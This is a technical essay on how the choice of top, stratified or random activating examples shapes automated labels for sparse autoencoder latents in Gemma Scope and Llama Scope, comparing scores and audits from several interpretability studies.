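Paulo and colleagues likewise note that a test on the strongest activations would not have revealed the weakness of their top-sample labels. Such tests are common. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 paper on having crowd workers judge labels, existing crowdsourced evaluations typically use only the inputs with the highest activations. Van der Ben and colleagues compute their detection score from top-activating texts and random ones. Neither practice would reveal that a label fails on weak activations.

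The decile test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, which favours the broad label. In a corpus of 100,000 contexts, 100 of which activate the latent, the broad label would produce 11 more hits than the narrow one, but also about 7,000 more false alarms. Someone using the label to search that corpus would probably prefer the narrow one.

### Why random and stratified samples score alike

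Random sampling and sampling equally from bands of equal count give the same mix of activation strengths on average. The mix in a random sample varies by chance, but this variation mostly averages out over 500 latents. It is also small with 40 examples per latent. The chance that a random sample contains nothing from the strongest tenth of a latent's contexts is about $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%. With ten examples it would be $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and fixed quotas would matter more.

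The stratified sample scores marginally higher than the random sample. Its medians and quartiles are higher in eight of the table's nine comparisons and equal in the ninth. But all nine comparisons come from the same two sets of labels, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

Another of the study's experiments gives some idea of how much the medians vary between runs. Paulo and colleagues tested how many examples the explainer needs, and their run with 40 had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and 0.68 on embeddings. Its fuzzing median differs by 0.01 from the one in the sampling experiment if it used a stratified sample, and its embedding median differs by 0.02 if it used a random one. These differences between runs of what should be the same procedure are about as large as those between stratified and random samples, so the scores give little reason to prefer either, at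 least with 40 examples.

Later studies sample examples differently. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which labels latents that respond to medical text, uses 40 examples from across the quantiles. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows its explainers up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile. The ten strongest also lie in the top quartile, so up to half of the examples in the prompt come from that quartile. This mixture might keep some of the specificity of a top sample while still including weak activations, but the Gemma experiment did not test a mixture like this.

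### Sampling against other settings

Paulo and colleagues also changed other settings on latents of the same model, so we can compare the effect of sampling with the effects of those settings. Each row below gives the change in the median score.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sample to stratified | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Random sample to stratified | +0.01 | 0 | +0.02 |
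| 10 examples to 20 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| 20 examples to 40 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 40 examples to 60 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Llama 8B as explainer to Llama 70B | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Llama 70B as explainer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Going from 10 examples to 40 helps about as much as replacing a top sample with a stratified one, and unlike the change of sample, it raises all three scores. Scores stop improving beyond 40 examples, at least for this explainer. Some of the gain may come from broader coverage, since ten random contexts often miss whole ranges of activation strength and 40 rarely do. Paulo and colleagues did not vary the sample and the number of examples together, so their results can't separate the effect of coverage from that of number. It would be useful to know whether ten stratified examples do as well as 40 random ones, because the shorter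 prompt uses fewer tokens.

The size of the explainer has a larger effect on fuzzing and detection, up to a point. Labels by Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than those by the 8B version on every measure, but labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models available, scored barely higher than Llama 70B's except on embeddings. Paulo and colleagues suggest that Claude might have done better with prompts written for it. These models are now old, and the experiment can't show whether a current explainer would make better use of a mixed sample.

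Paulo and colleagues report results for the 8B model as an explainer and, separately, as a scorer, but the fuzzing and detection results in both sets are identical down to the quartiles. They may come from a single run in which the 8B model did both jobs. If so, some of the 0.06 drop would be due to worse scoring rather than worse labels. The embedding score doesn't use Llama as a scorer, and it still fell by 0.03 with the smaller explainer, so the labels themselves were probably worse.

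Other choices unrelated to the explainer affect scores about as much as how the examples are sampled. Collecting the examples from the Pile rather than RedPajama-v2 raised the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.76. Latents from the 16,000-latent dictionary scored 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.70 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for the 131,000-latent dictionary. All of these effects are small compared with the difference between latents and neurons. Labels for Gemma's neurons scored 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token.

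An explainer needs no more computation to read 40 mixed examples than 40 strong ones, whereas a larger model or a longer prompt adds computation for every latent. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents, a gain of a few hundredths from a better sample is therefore worth taking if detection and fuzzing measure how well the labels serve their purpose.

But the median could change only a little even if some labels got much better or much worse. Among the Gemma latents that Paulo and colleagues describe individually, one that responds to buffers got a far better label from a broad sample, and one that responds to food got a far better label from a top sample.

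## Two Gemma latents that need opposite samples

Both latents come from sparse autoencoders with 131,000 latents each, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. The buffer latent is number 209 in layer 8, and the food latent is number 293 in layer 32. Paulo and colleagues labelled each latent once from top examples and once from random examples, then scored both labels.

| Latent | Sample | What the label describes | Fuzzing | Detection |
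|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer (209) | Top | Buffers, as things that separate or protect | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer (209) | Random | Buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food (293) | Top | Food and events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food (293) | Random | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

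The random sample raises the detection score by 0.19 for the buffer latent but lowers it by 0.35 for the food latent. That leaves the food latent's score only slightly above what a label written for a different latent would get.

### The buffer latent

The random contexts for latent 209 mention Civil War buffs, Easter buffets, the television character Buffy, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and a council that "rebuffs" calls from a mayor. These words share the letters "buff" but little meaning. The letters don't explain every context, since one is about a campaign that would "cushion the blow" of a retirement.

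The label from the top sample covers several technical senses of "buffer", including physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing, but it is too narrow because it leaves out the other words that contain "buff".

The detection score, an average of recall and specificity, shows roughly how much it leaves out. Since specificity can't exceed 1,

$$\text{label recall} \ge 2 \times \text{score} - 1.$$

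This gives a recall of at least 0.48 for the label from the top sample and at least 0.86 for the other label. Random web text rarely mentions buffers, so specificity is probably close to 1 for both labels, and the true recalls are probably close to these lower bounds. If so, the top-sample label misses about half of the activating test texts.

Buffers must activate the latent more strongly than the other words do, because chance can't explain why the top sample led to such a label. If half of the activating contexts contained other words and activation strength didn't depend on the word, about 20 of the 40 top examples would contain other words. The chance that none would is $0.5^{40}$, less than one in a trillion.

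The label from the random sample is much better, but it lists words without stating what they have in common. It leaves out "buffets", "Buffon" and "rebuffs". A label such as "the letters 'buff' in any word, especially 'buffer'" would be shorter and cover them all.

### The food latent

The food label's detection score of 0.89 means that its recall is at least 0.78. The test covers all ten deciles equally, so the scorer recognized food in most of the weakly activating texts too. It wasn't accepting every text, because specificity must also be at least 0.78. These scores rule out the simplest explanation for the latent's bad label, which is that its weak activations have nothing to do with food.

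If the test texts are typical, about 31 of the 40 random contexts the explainer read would also have fit the food label. The explainer still wrote a label about prepositions and articles.

One possible reason is that recognizing a theme is easier than discovering it. A scorer whose instructions include the word "food" can accept a passage that mentions a meal in passing, while an explainer has to identify meals as what many such passages have in common. The brackets around the active tokens may also have misled the explainer. If those tokens were often words like "of" or "some" in the weaker contexts, the pattern would have looked grammatical. Paulo and colleagues did not test either explanation, but they write that random examples can "confuse the explainer model" when the pattern is clearer in the top examples.

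The paper's main text associates overly broad labels with stratified samples, although this label came from a random sample. Both kinds of sample have the same mix of activation strengths on average, so either can produce a label that is too broad.

### Activations as a mixture of groups

We can describe both cases by dividing a latent's activating contexts into groups, such as "buffer", "Buffy" and "buffet". Let $\pi_k$ be the share of contexts in group $k$, and $G_k(t)$ the fraction of that group with a strength above $t$. Among contexts stronger than $t$, the group's share is

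$$\pi_k(t) = \frac{\pi_k\,G_k(t)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,G_j(t)}.$$

A random sample contains the groups in proportion to $\pi_k$. A top sample contains them in proportion to $\pi_k(t)$ for a high $t$, which can be very different. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 contexts are about buffers and 500 contain other words, and that 39 of the 40 strongest are about buffers. A top sample of 40 then gives the explainer one example of the other words, while a random sample of 40 gives it about 20.

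This leads to a prediction for each kind of latent.

| Kind of latent | Likely label from a top sample | Likely label from a broad sample |
|---|---|---|
| Several unrelated meanings, one much stronger | Only the strongest meaning | A list of the common meanings, or a vague phrase |
| One word form with many senses | The sense that activates it most | The word form, if the explainer notices it |
| A clear theme when strong, varied contexts when weak | The theme | A vague phrase |
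| One meaning at every strength | That meaning | That meaning |

A top sample works worst when all its examples come from one small group of contexts. If that group makes up 4% of the latent's contexts, a label that describes it perfectly has a recall of 0.04 and a detection score of about 0.52.

Two latents in a dictionary of the same width, for layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, seem to have a single meaning each. Neuronpedia labels latent 78225 as references to buffers in biochemical processes. It gives latent 77417 two labels, one about data buffers in programming and the other "buf in code". If those labels are right, a top sample and a random one should lead to much the same description of either latent.

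Latents that ignore the sense of a word seem to be common, at least in smaller models. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses, such as the financial and the riverside "bank". They looked for latents that were active on such a word but activated almost equally for both senses. These made up 18–32% of the active latents in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and 19–36% in Pythia-410M. A GPT-2 dictionary four times as wide gave almost the same result.

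These percentages don't measure how many latents track a particular word. One of the GPT-2 latents has similar activations across the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Ait Hou and Hwa say the latent encodes word form, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it may simply be unselective. Either way, Neuronpedia's label for it, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is far too narrow.

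They also found that word form matters less in GPT-2's later layers. They compared how much neuron activations overlap for the same word in different senses and for different words with the same meaning. They then divided the difference by the full range of overlap, from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense. This ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. The two Gemma latents would fit a similar trend, since the word-form latent is in layer 8 of 42 and the thematic one is in layer 32, but two latents are too few to establish it.

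These two latents also can't show how common each kind is, because Paulo and colleagues chose them to illustrate opposite failures. Measuring the rates would take an audit of many latents. The rates matter because a random sample can lower the score on one kind of latent more than it raises the score on the other. If every latent behaved like one of these two, a random sample would improve the average detection score only if buffer-like latents outnumbered food-like ones by nearly two to one.

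### When a random sample misses a group

A broad sample can also miss a meaning by chance. If contexts with that meaning make up a share $p$ of the activating contexts, a random sample of $n$ contexts includes none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Group's share of activating contexts | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
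| 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

With 40 random examples, the explainer will usually get at least one from a 5% group, but it has little better than an even chance of getting one from a 2% group. It would need 149 random examples for a 95% chance of getting one from a 2% group.

One example may not be enough, because the explainer's instructions allow it to ignore uninformative examples. A sample of 40 contains an average of two examples from a 5% group, and the chance that it contains fewer than three is about 0.68.

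Stratifying helps only when a group is concentrated at one level of strength. If a 5% group lies entirely in one decile, it makes up half of that decile. Four draws from the decile then miss the group with probability $0.5^4$, or about 0.06, compared with 0.13 without stratifying. For a 2% group within one decile, the probability of missing it falls only from 0.45 to 0.41.

Missing a group of examples does more harm when the groups are unrelated. If a latent has one main group with 60% of its examples and eight others with 5% each, a random sample of 40 misses at least one of the eight about 69% of the time. The explainer can still infer the rule from the sampled words if the groups are different words containing "buff", but it can't infer a missing group whose meaning is unrelated to the others.

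The omission won't show up in the detection score either. A label that misses a group making up 5% of the activating examples loses at most 0.05 in recall, which lowers its detection score by at most 0.025. That is less than the typical error from the choice of test texts.

### Several labels for one latent

Part of the difficulty is that the explainer has to fit everything into one short description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a neuron's strongly activating texts as a mixture of components and looks for one explanation per component. A language model first drafts a broad description from the top texts. The method then splits the draft into single conditions, groups similar ones, and revises an explanation for each group by checking it against the neuron's activations.

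The method produced around five explanations per neuron for Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the correlation with real activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The main experiment compares the method only with a version that skips revision, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from having several explanations. The method also splits the draft rather than the texts, so it can't recover a group that the draft left out.

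Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group the texts themselves by content. They take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a corpus, ranked by the unit's average activation, convert each into a vector that represents its content, and sort the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in each cluster and writes a label for that cluster.

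Gemini writes ten texts that fit a label, and the label's score is how often one of these texts activates the latent more than a random text does. A score of 0.5 is what we would expect by chance.

| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Gemma Scope latents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five cluster labels | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Single label from a rival method | 0.64 | 0.58 |

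Part of GPT-2's high score of 0.85 comes simply from picking the best of five labels. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the labels among neurons, the best of five wrong labels still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single labels. The average cluster label also scored no better than OpenAI's. But the gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is good evidence that at least one of the five labels usually describes something real.

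On Gemma Scope, the best cluster label scored slightly below the rival method's single label, but with only 60 latents, the uncertainty is larger than the difference. The five labels for each latent were also more alike for Gemma than for any other model in the study, so there may have been fewer separate meanings to find.

The selection of excerpts may also have caused problems. The top 1% is taken from the whole corpus, including text where the latent is inactive. If a latent is active in only 0.2% of excerpts, four-fifths of that top 1% would have no activation. For a latent that is active more often, the method can miss weaker activations, as top samples usually do. It might well produce separate labels for the buffer latent's chemical, digital and physical buffers and still leave out Buffy.

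Clustering a random sample would avoid that. A thousand random contexts would include about 50 from a 5% group, enough to form a cluster, and each prompt would stay short. Clustering might also separate the food latent's food passages from the unrelated ones. Neither study tried this. Fixing the number of clusters at five would still merge some groups in a latent that has eight small ones.

More labels also mean more false alarms. If a scorer accepts a text that fits any of five labels, and each label alone has a specificity of 0.97, the specificity of the set could be as low as 0.85. Recall would have to rise by 0.12 to make up for the drop. Kopf and colleagues score each label separately, so their results don't include these extra false alarms. Their procedure takes about nine minutes per unit on one A100 GPU. A dictionary of 131,000 latents would take more than two years at that rate,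 unless some of the work could be shared across units.

Another approach changes the dictionary so that fewer latents need several labels. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an autoencoder with a penalty on latents that can be split into simpler ones. In an ordinary autoencoder, one latent responded to "cookies" in both recipes and web technology, and its label mixed the two senses. With the penalty, two latents specialized in the web sense. The label for one of them, about privacy and user tracking, scored 0.541 on the study's own version of fuzzing, compared with 0.493 for the mixed label.

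## The samples behind the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope labels

Most people who work with Gemma Scope or Llama Scope look up labels instead of writing their own. Labelers usually applied one procedure to a whole dictionary, so latents like the buffer and food ones got the same kind of sample. Neuronpedia's default labels for both suites appear to come from top samples, while EleutherAI's labels for Gemma 2 9B probably come from stratified ones.

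### Neuronpedia's default labels

Neuronpedia's entry for each latent lists the method and model used to generate each label, and the corpus the displayed examples came from. The table is based on entries for a few latents in each group, so some layers may differ.

| Latents | Labelling method | Explainer | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 9B | oai_token-act-pair | GPT-4o mini | 3.1 million tokens of the Pile |
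| Gemma Scope, 27B | np_acts-logits-general | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 million tokens of the Pile |
| Llama Scope | oai_token-act-pair | GPT-4o mini | 3.1 million tokens of SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope 2, 27B | np_acts-logits-general | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 122 million tokens of chat data |

The first method is OpenAI's procedure from 2023, which Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia adapted for newer models. The description in Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* mentions OpenAI's default prompts but not the number of examples or how they are chosen. OpenAI itself used the five excerpts with the highest activation. While listing this method's faults in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) writes that most labelling methods show the explainer only the top activations. So the default labels for Gemma 2 9B and Llama Scope are very likely based on only the top-activating examples, though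 the number of examples is unknown.

Lin's post introduced a replacement that still uses strong activations but adds information about the latent's effect on the model's output. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, the explainer receives 24 tokens around each maximum activation, the most active token, the tokens that came directly after the most active ones, and the ten next tokens that the latent promotes most. Neuronpedia ran this method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders.

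The extra information changed the label of one latent in layer 21. The old method described it as a mixture of locations, political words and code, but its ten promoted tokens were all names of cities, and the new label is "cities". In layer 20, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled another latent "citation numbers" under the old method. The token after the most active one was an "8" in every example, and the new method produced the label "say 8".

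A broader sample would probably not have fixed either label, because the explainer lacked information about the latent's effect in one case and overlooked the next token in the other. But a correct label based on output can still do badly in detection, since a latent may promote city names on text that doesn't mention a city.

The third method, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the explainer the same kinds of information with fewer instructions. Its settings don't give the number of examples either, but one label indicates it. For a transcoder latent in layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B, Gemini returned its working notes instead of a label, and Neuronpedia stored them. The notes list the ten most active tokens: "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked" four times, "time" twice, and "DIAG". They describe the excerpts as the top activating texts, so at least this label came from a top sample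 of ten.

All four instances of "locked" seem to come from one repetitive text, so the explainer had fewer than ten independent examples. Top samples are prone to this problem because nearly identical passages activate a latent about equally strongly. If one passage is among the strongest, its copies probably are too. If four such copies were among 1,000 contexts, a random sample of 40 would include an average of 0.16 of them. Removing duplicates before sampling would therefore help a top sample much more than a random one.

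Neuronpedia's fuzzing score draws equally on all levels of activation, so it tests a default label mostly on weaker activations than those its explainer was given. The entries for one latent in Gemma 2 27B and one in Gemma 3 27B show no scores.

### EleutherAI's labels for Gemma 2 9B

Together with Neuronpedia, Paulo and colleagues released a second set of labels for Gemma 2 9B. It covers the 16,000-latent dictionaries for the residual stream and the MLP, and the 131,000-latent dictionaries for the residual stream. In their general method, they give the explainer 40 examples from different quantiles. They don't repeat this or describe another rule in the release note, so the examples for these labels were probably a stratified sample.

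They estimate that writing labels this way costs about $200 per million latents. The 131,000-latent dictionaries contain about 5.5 million latents across the 42 layers, so labelling them all would cost roughly $1,100. Many research groups could therefore afford to label every latent twice, once from a top sample and once from a stratified one, though scoring both labels would cost far more.

A latent in the 16,000-latent residual stream dictionaries can already have both kinds of label, one from each organization. If the two labels differ, the reason could be sampling, but it could also be the explainer, corpus or prompt, since the organizations used different ones.

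Latent 119906 in layer 17 of Llama Scope has two very different labels, even though both explainers apparently received strongly activating examples. Neuronpedia's default label, by GPT-4o mini, is "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". A user later had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the latent with a method called eleuther_acts_top20, which, judging by its name, uses the 20 strongest examples. Claude's 29-word label is much broader, covering explanatory text in general, including tutorials and transitions between sections. The explainer and the prompt probably account for more of the difference than the strength of the examples does.

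### Two collections of Llama latents

EleutherAI's release also includes labels for latents of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Llama Scope covers. These latents come from separate dictionaries, which EleutherAI trained on RedPajama-v2, whereas the Llama Scope dictionaries were trained on SlimPajama. Paulo and colleagues give the width of EleutherAI's dictionaries as 262,000 latents, but as 65,000 in one appendix. If the first figure is correct, the Llama Scope dictionaries are smaller.

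The labels for EleutherAI's dictionaries received the highest median scores in the study.

| Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP, 262,000 latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |

These scores don't show which sample works best for Llama, because Paulo and colleagues report only one set of labels for each dictionary. They also don't show that Llama is easier to interpret than Gemma. Labels for Llama's neurons scored lower on fuzzing than labels for Gemma's (0.55 against 0.62) when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token.

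The dictionaries' greater width may have helped, since in Gemma the wider dictionary also scored higher. It may also have helped that they were labelled on the corpus EleutherAI used to train them, whereas the Gemma autoencoders were trained on different text. Neither advantage would carry over to Llama Scope labels written from another corpus.

### What the Llama Scope paper tested

He et al. did their own check of Llama Scope. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o only the 20 contexts with the highest activation and had it write a description and rate how consistent the examples were. A rating of 5 meant a clear pattern with no exceptions, 3 meant a clear overall pattern with quite a few exceptions, and 1 meant no discernible pattern.

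The check covered 768 latents, with 128 from each of six dictionaries. At each of layers 7, 15 and 23, one dictionary came from a TopK autoencoder and one from an ordinary autoencoder, which doesn't limit the number of active latents. GPT-4o judged about 10% of the latents uninterpretable, and the researchers agreed with it when they read a subset themselves.

The rating is based on the same 20 contexts as the description, so it can't detect a label that is too narrow. If all 20 contexts for the buffer latent were about buffers, its label could get a 5 even if many weaker activations came from "Buffy" or "buffet". The rating also uses no text on which the latent is inactive, so it can't detect a label that is too broad.

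The choice of sample may also have affected the comparison between the two kinds of autoencoder. He et al. found no significant difference in the ratings, but they based those ratings on the 20 strongest contexts. TopK is supposed to help by removing weak activations, which this sample leaves out for both kinds. He et al. acknowledge this limitation.

They also report that a 131,000-latent dictionary has a latent that activates "exclusively" on Brexit, while the smaller dictionaries have only a more general latent for historical movements. They take this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn new concepts. GPT-4o described these latents from their top examples, which could show that the strongest activations concern Brexit but not that all of them do. Testing whether the latent activates only on Brexit would take a random sample of its activations.

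### The missing comparison on Llama Scope

No published experiment appears to compare top, stratified and random samples on Llama Scope latents. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares methods of writing labels on the 32,000-latent Llama Scope dictionaries and the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope ones. It includes Neuronpedia's default labels and labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ranking such methods can isolate the effect of the sample only if everything else stays the same.

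*SAEExplainer* also uses Neuronpedia's default labels in the first stage of training its explainers. If those labels are too narrow because they came from top samples, the new explainers may learn to write narrow labels too. A second stage of training might correct this, but the same risk applies to anyone who reuses public labels as training data.

For now, the best evidence for Llama Scope is the Gemma experiment, in which broad samples slightly raised detection and fuzzing scores. Both suites use a threshold to cut off weak activations, which is some reason to expect similar results. But they set their thresholds differently, and random samples could confuse the explainer more in a suite that keeps more weak, unrelated activations.

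The cost of an experiment doesn't explain the gap. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, labelling 500 Llama Scope latents from each of the three samples would cost about 30 cents. Testing all 1,500 labels on 200 texts each would cost about $38 for detection and fuzzing together. Running Llama 3.1 8B over a corpus to collect the activations would add to the cost.

### When there is little to choose from

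The choice of sample matters only for latents with enough activating examples. If a latent has 40 contexts or fewer, a top sample, a stratified sample and a random sample of 40 all contain the same texts. With $N$ contexts, where $N$ is at least 40, a random sample and a top sample have on average

$$\frac{40 \times 40}{N}$$

examples in common. That is 32 of the 40 when $N$ is 50, 16 when $N$ is 100, and fewer than two when $N$ is 1,000.

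Many latents are rare enough for this to matter. In the 131,000-latent Gemma dictionaries, 30% of latents, or about 39,000 in a typical layer, fired no more than 200 times on RedPajama-v2. In the 16,000-latent dictionaries, Paulo and colleagues found that only around 10% fired so rarely. These figures count activations, and one context can contain several. A latent that fires 200 times, on five tokens in each context, has 40 contexts and would need another 100 for the usual test.

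Sequence length also matters. When Paulo and colleagues switched from 256-token sequences to 1,024-token ones, the length used in training, the share of latents in the larger dictionaries that never fired fell from 15% to 5%. Some latents apparently fire only after more preceding text than a 256-token sequence can hold, and changing how the stored contexts are sampled can't recover examples that were never collected.

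Changing the corpus can change which latents get a label. van der Ben and colleagues tested latents of Apertus 8B, another open language model, on four corpora. At least 221 of the latents they sampled were active on each corpus, but only 189 were active on all four. They normally give their explainer the ten sentences with the highest activation, but they include any latent that activates on at least one sentence, so some labels are based on fewer than ten.

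The size of the corpus also changes what a top sample contains. If a latent fires once in every 100,000 tokens, each time in a separate context, Neuronpedia's 3.1 million tokens for Gemma Scope would contain about 31 activations, and the ten strongest would be about a third of them. The 122 million tokens for Gemma Scope 2 would contain about 1,220, and the ten strongest would be less than 1%. The ten strongest are a much narrower sample in the larger corpus, while the mix of strengths in a random sample stays the same on average. A researcher who collects more text and keeps taking the top ten may get narrower labels.

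The choice of examples could also affect comparisons between rare and common latents. In the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report that labels for rarer latents tend to score slightly higher in Gemma 3 1B. They give the explainer texts on which the latent fires and texts on which it doesn't, but they don't say how they chose the first group. If they used the strongest activations, those examples would cover a larger share of a rare latent's activation range than of a common one's. Labels for rare latents could then score higher even if the latents were no easier to describe.

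## An audit of fifty Gemma Scope labels

Detection and fuzzing scores can show that a label is poor, but not what is wrong with it. For their LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne read fifty Gemma Scope labels and judged 19 faulty. A different sample of examples might have corrected up to eight of these. In a second experiment, an AI agent that could request strongly activating, weakly activating and non-activating examples scored no better than the standard procedure.

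### Nineteen faulty labels

The fifty latents are the first in a dictionary of about 16,000 for the residual stream at layer 20 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The order of the latents has no known meaning, so the first fifty should represent the dictionary about as well as a random sample. Parkhamchuk and Payne collected activations over 30 million tokens of MiniPile, a small version of the Pile. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote the labels through Delphi.

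The researchers also wrote their own label for each latent and judged Delphi's labels by five criteria. A good label covers most of the latent's activations, takes one or two short sentences, holds up on edge cases and weaker activations, has clear limits, and mentions the latent's effect on the model's output if there is a clear one. A label that missed any criterion counted as a failure.

| Fault | Labels | Example |
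|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Latent 20: long lists of tokens that leave out a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Misses that the latent is better described by its effect on output | 7 | Latent 11: describes the input, but the latent anticipates a next token related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Latent 36: "short substrings", for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
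| Hard to read | 3 | Latent 44: 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges, for times in formal event announcements |

This is a strict standard. The ten labels in the second and fourth rows may still sort texts well, and latent 11's label scored 85.5% in detection.

With fifty latents, the 38% failure rate is compatible with a rate between about 26% and 52% in the whole dictionary. The count also depends on who judges the labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't mention a second, independent judge, and experts often disagree about such cases. In *DECODE*, three interpretability researchers sorted latents into similar categories, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.48 to 0.66.

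Those three researchers studied a much larger set, all 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary at layer 31. They rated 45–51% of the latents as well explained. They attributed most of the failures (43–46% of all latents) to the autoencoder, because the activating examples showed no coherent pattern. Only 5–9% had a pattern that the explainers had missed. These percentages are rough, because each researcher judged only about a hundred latents by hand and the classifier that extended their judgments to the rest performed poorly.

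### Which faults a different sample could correct

Parkhamchuk and Payne blame the seven labels in the first row on pipelines that "rely on max-activating examples", but Delphi may not rely on them. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer examples from different quantiles, and the post doesn't state which setting produced the fifty labels. If the explainer saw a stratified sample, these seven labels failed anyway, and some of the latents may need a top sample instead, as the food latent did.

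The post also doesn't separate labels that are too broad from those that are too narrow. It calls both "sensitivity" failures, but latent sensitivity is a different concept, a property of the latent itself. Weaker activating examples would mainly help the narrow ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes excessive breadth as a general problem of automatic labels. EleutherAI has since added an optional explainer to Delphi that also uses near misses. The documentation's sample settings give it 15 activating examples and five near misses.

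More examples might have helped with only one of the two wrong labels. Delphi's label for latent 6 was about the word "on", but the latent responds to nouns about television. If most of the examples contained phrases like "on TV", a few that mentioned a TV series without "on" would have ruled the label out. To label latent 36 correctly, the explainer had to identify that the active tokens end in the same letter. Language models process whole tokens rather than letters and often miss spelling patterns, so another forty examples might not have helped.

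Fixing the three unreadable labels mainly requires a stricter instruction about length. A new sample of activating examples could therefore plausibly correct at most eight of the fifty labels, namely those in the first row and the one for latent 6.

Some of the latents that looked incoherent in *DECODE* could be further cases. The three researchers judged each latent from 20 examples, five from each quarter of its activating examples ranked by strength, and a latent like the food one could look incoherent in such a sample. *DECODE* also notes that latents best described by their output may deserve their own category, so some of these may also have looked incoherent.

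### Latents that are easier to describe by their output

Paulo and colleagues give the example of latent 157 in the 131,000-latent dictionary for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. When it is active, the model tends to produce words about reputation. It activates on texts where such a word is likely to come next, and these texts have no simple description. Its label scores only 0.6 in detection. Describing the inputs would require the explainer to work out roughly what the language model computes before it predicts the word, while describing the output only requires recognizing that the predicted words are about reputation.

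More activating examples can't supply that information, whatever their strength. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to obtain it. The cheaper one takes the latent's direction $v$, its column in the decoder, and computes

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every possible next token. The explainer then reads the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. The other method holds the latent at a high activation while the model reads 32 random prompts, and it gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

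Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with labels from top examples on thousands of latents, including some from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They tested each label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the latent more strongly on average. For the output test, GPT-4o mini read three sets of generated text and had to pick the one generated with the latent amplified, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

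Labels from top examples generally did better on the input test, while labels from output tokens generally did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30 points. Labels that combined all three sources did best on both tests. On Gemma latents, their pass rate was 6–10 points higher than that of the best single method. The gain on the input test suggests that output tokens can also help an explainer interpret the activating texts.

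The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents from 16,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries.

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
| The output label is a more general version | 23% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

One latent from the third row, number 5635 in the layer 19 MLP dictionary, has top examples about political events and milestones but promotes tokens about days, weeks and months. Neither label is wrong, but a reader with only one of them would misjudge the latent. The comparison covers only labels that passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common in the dictionary as a whole.

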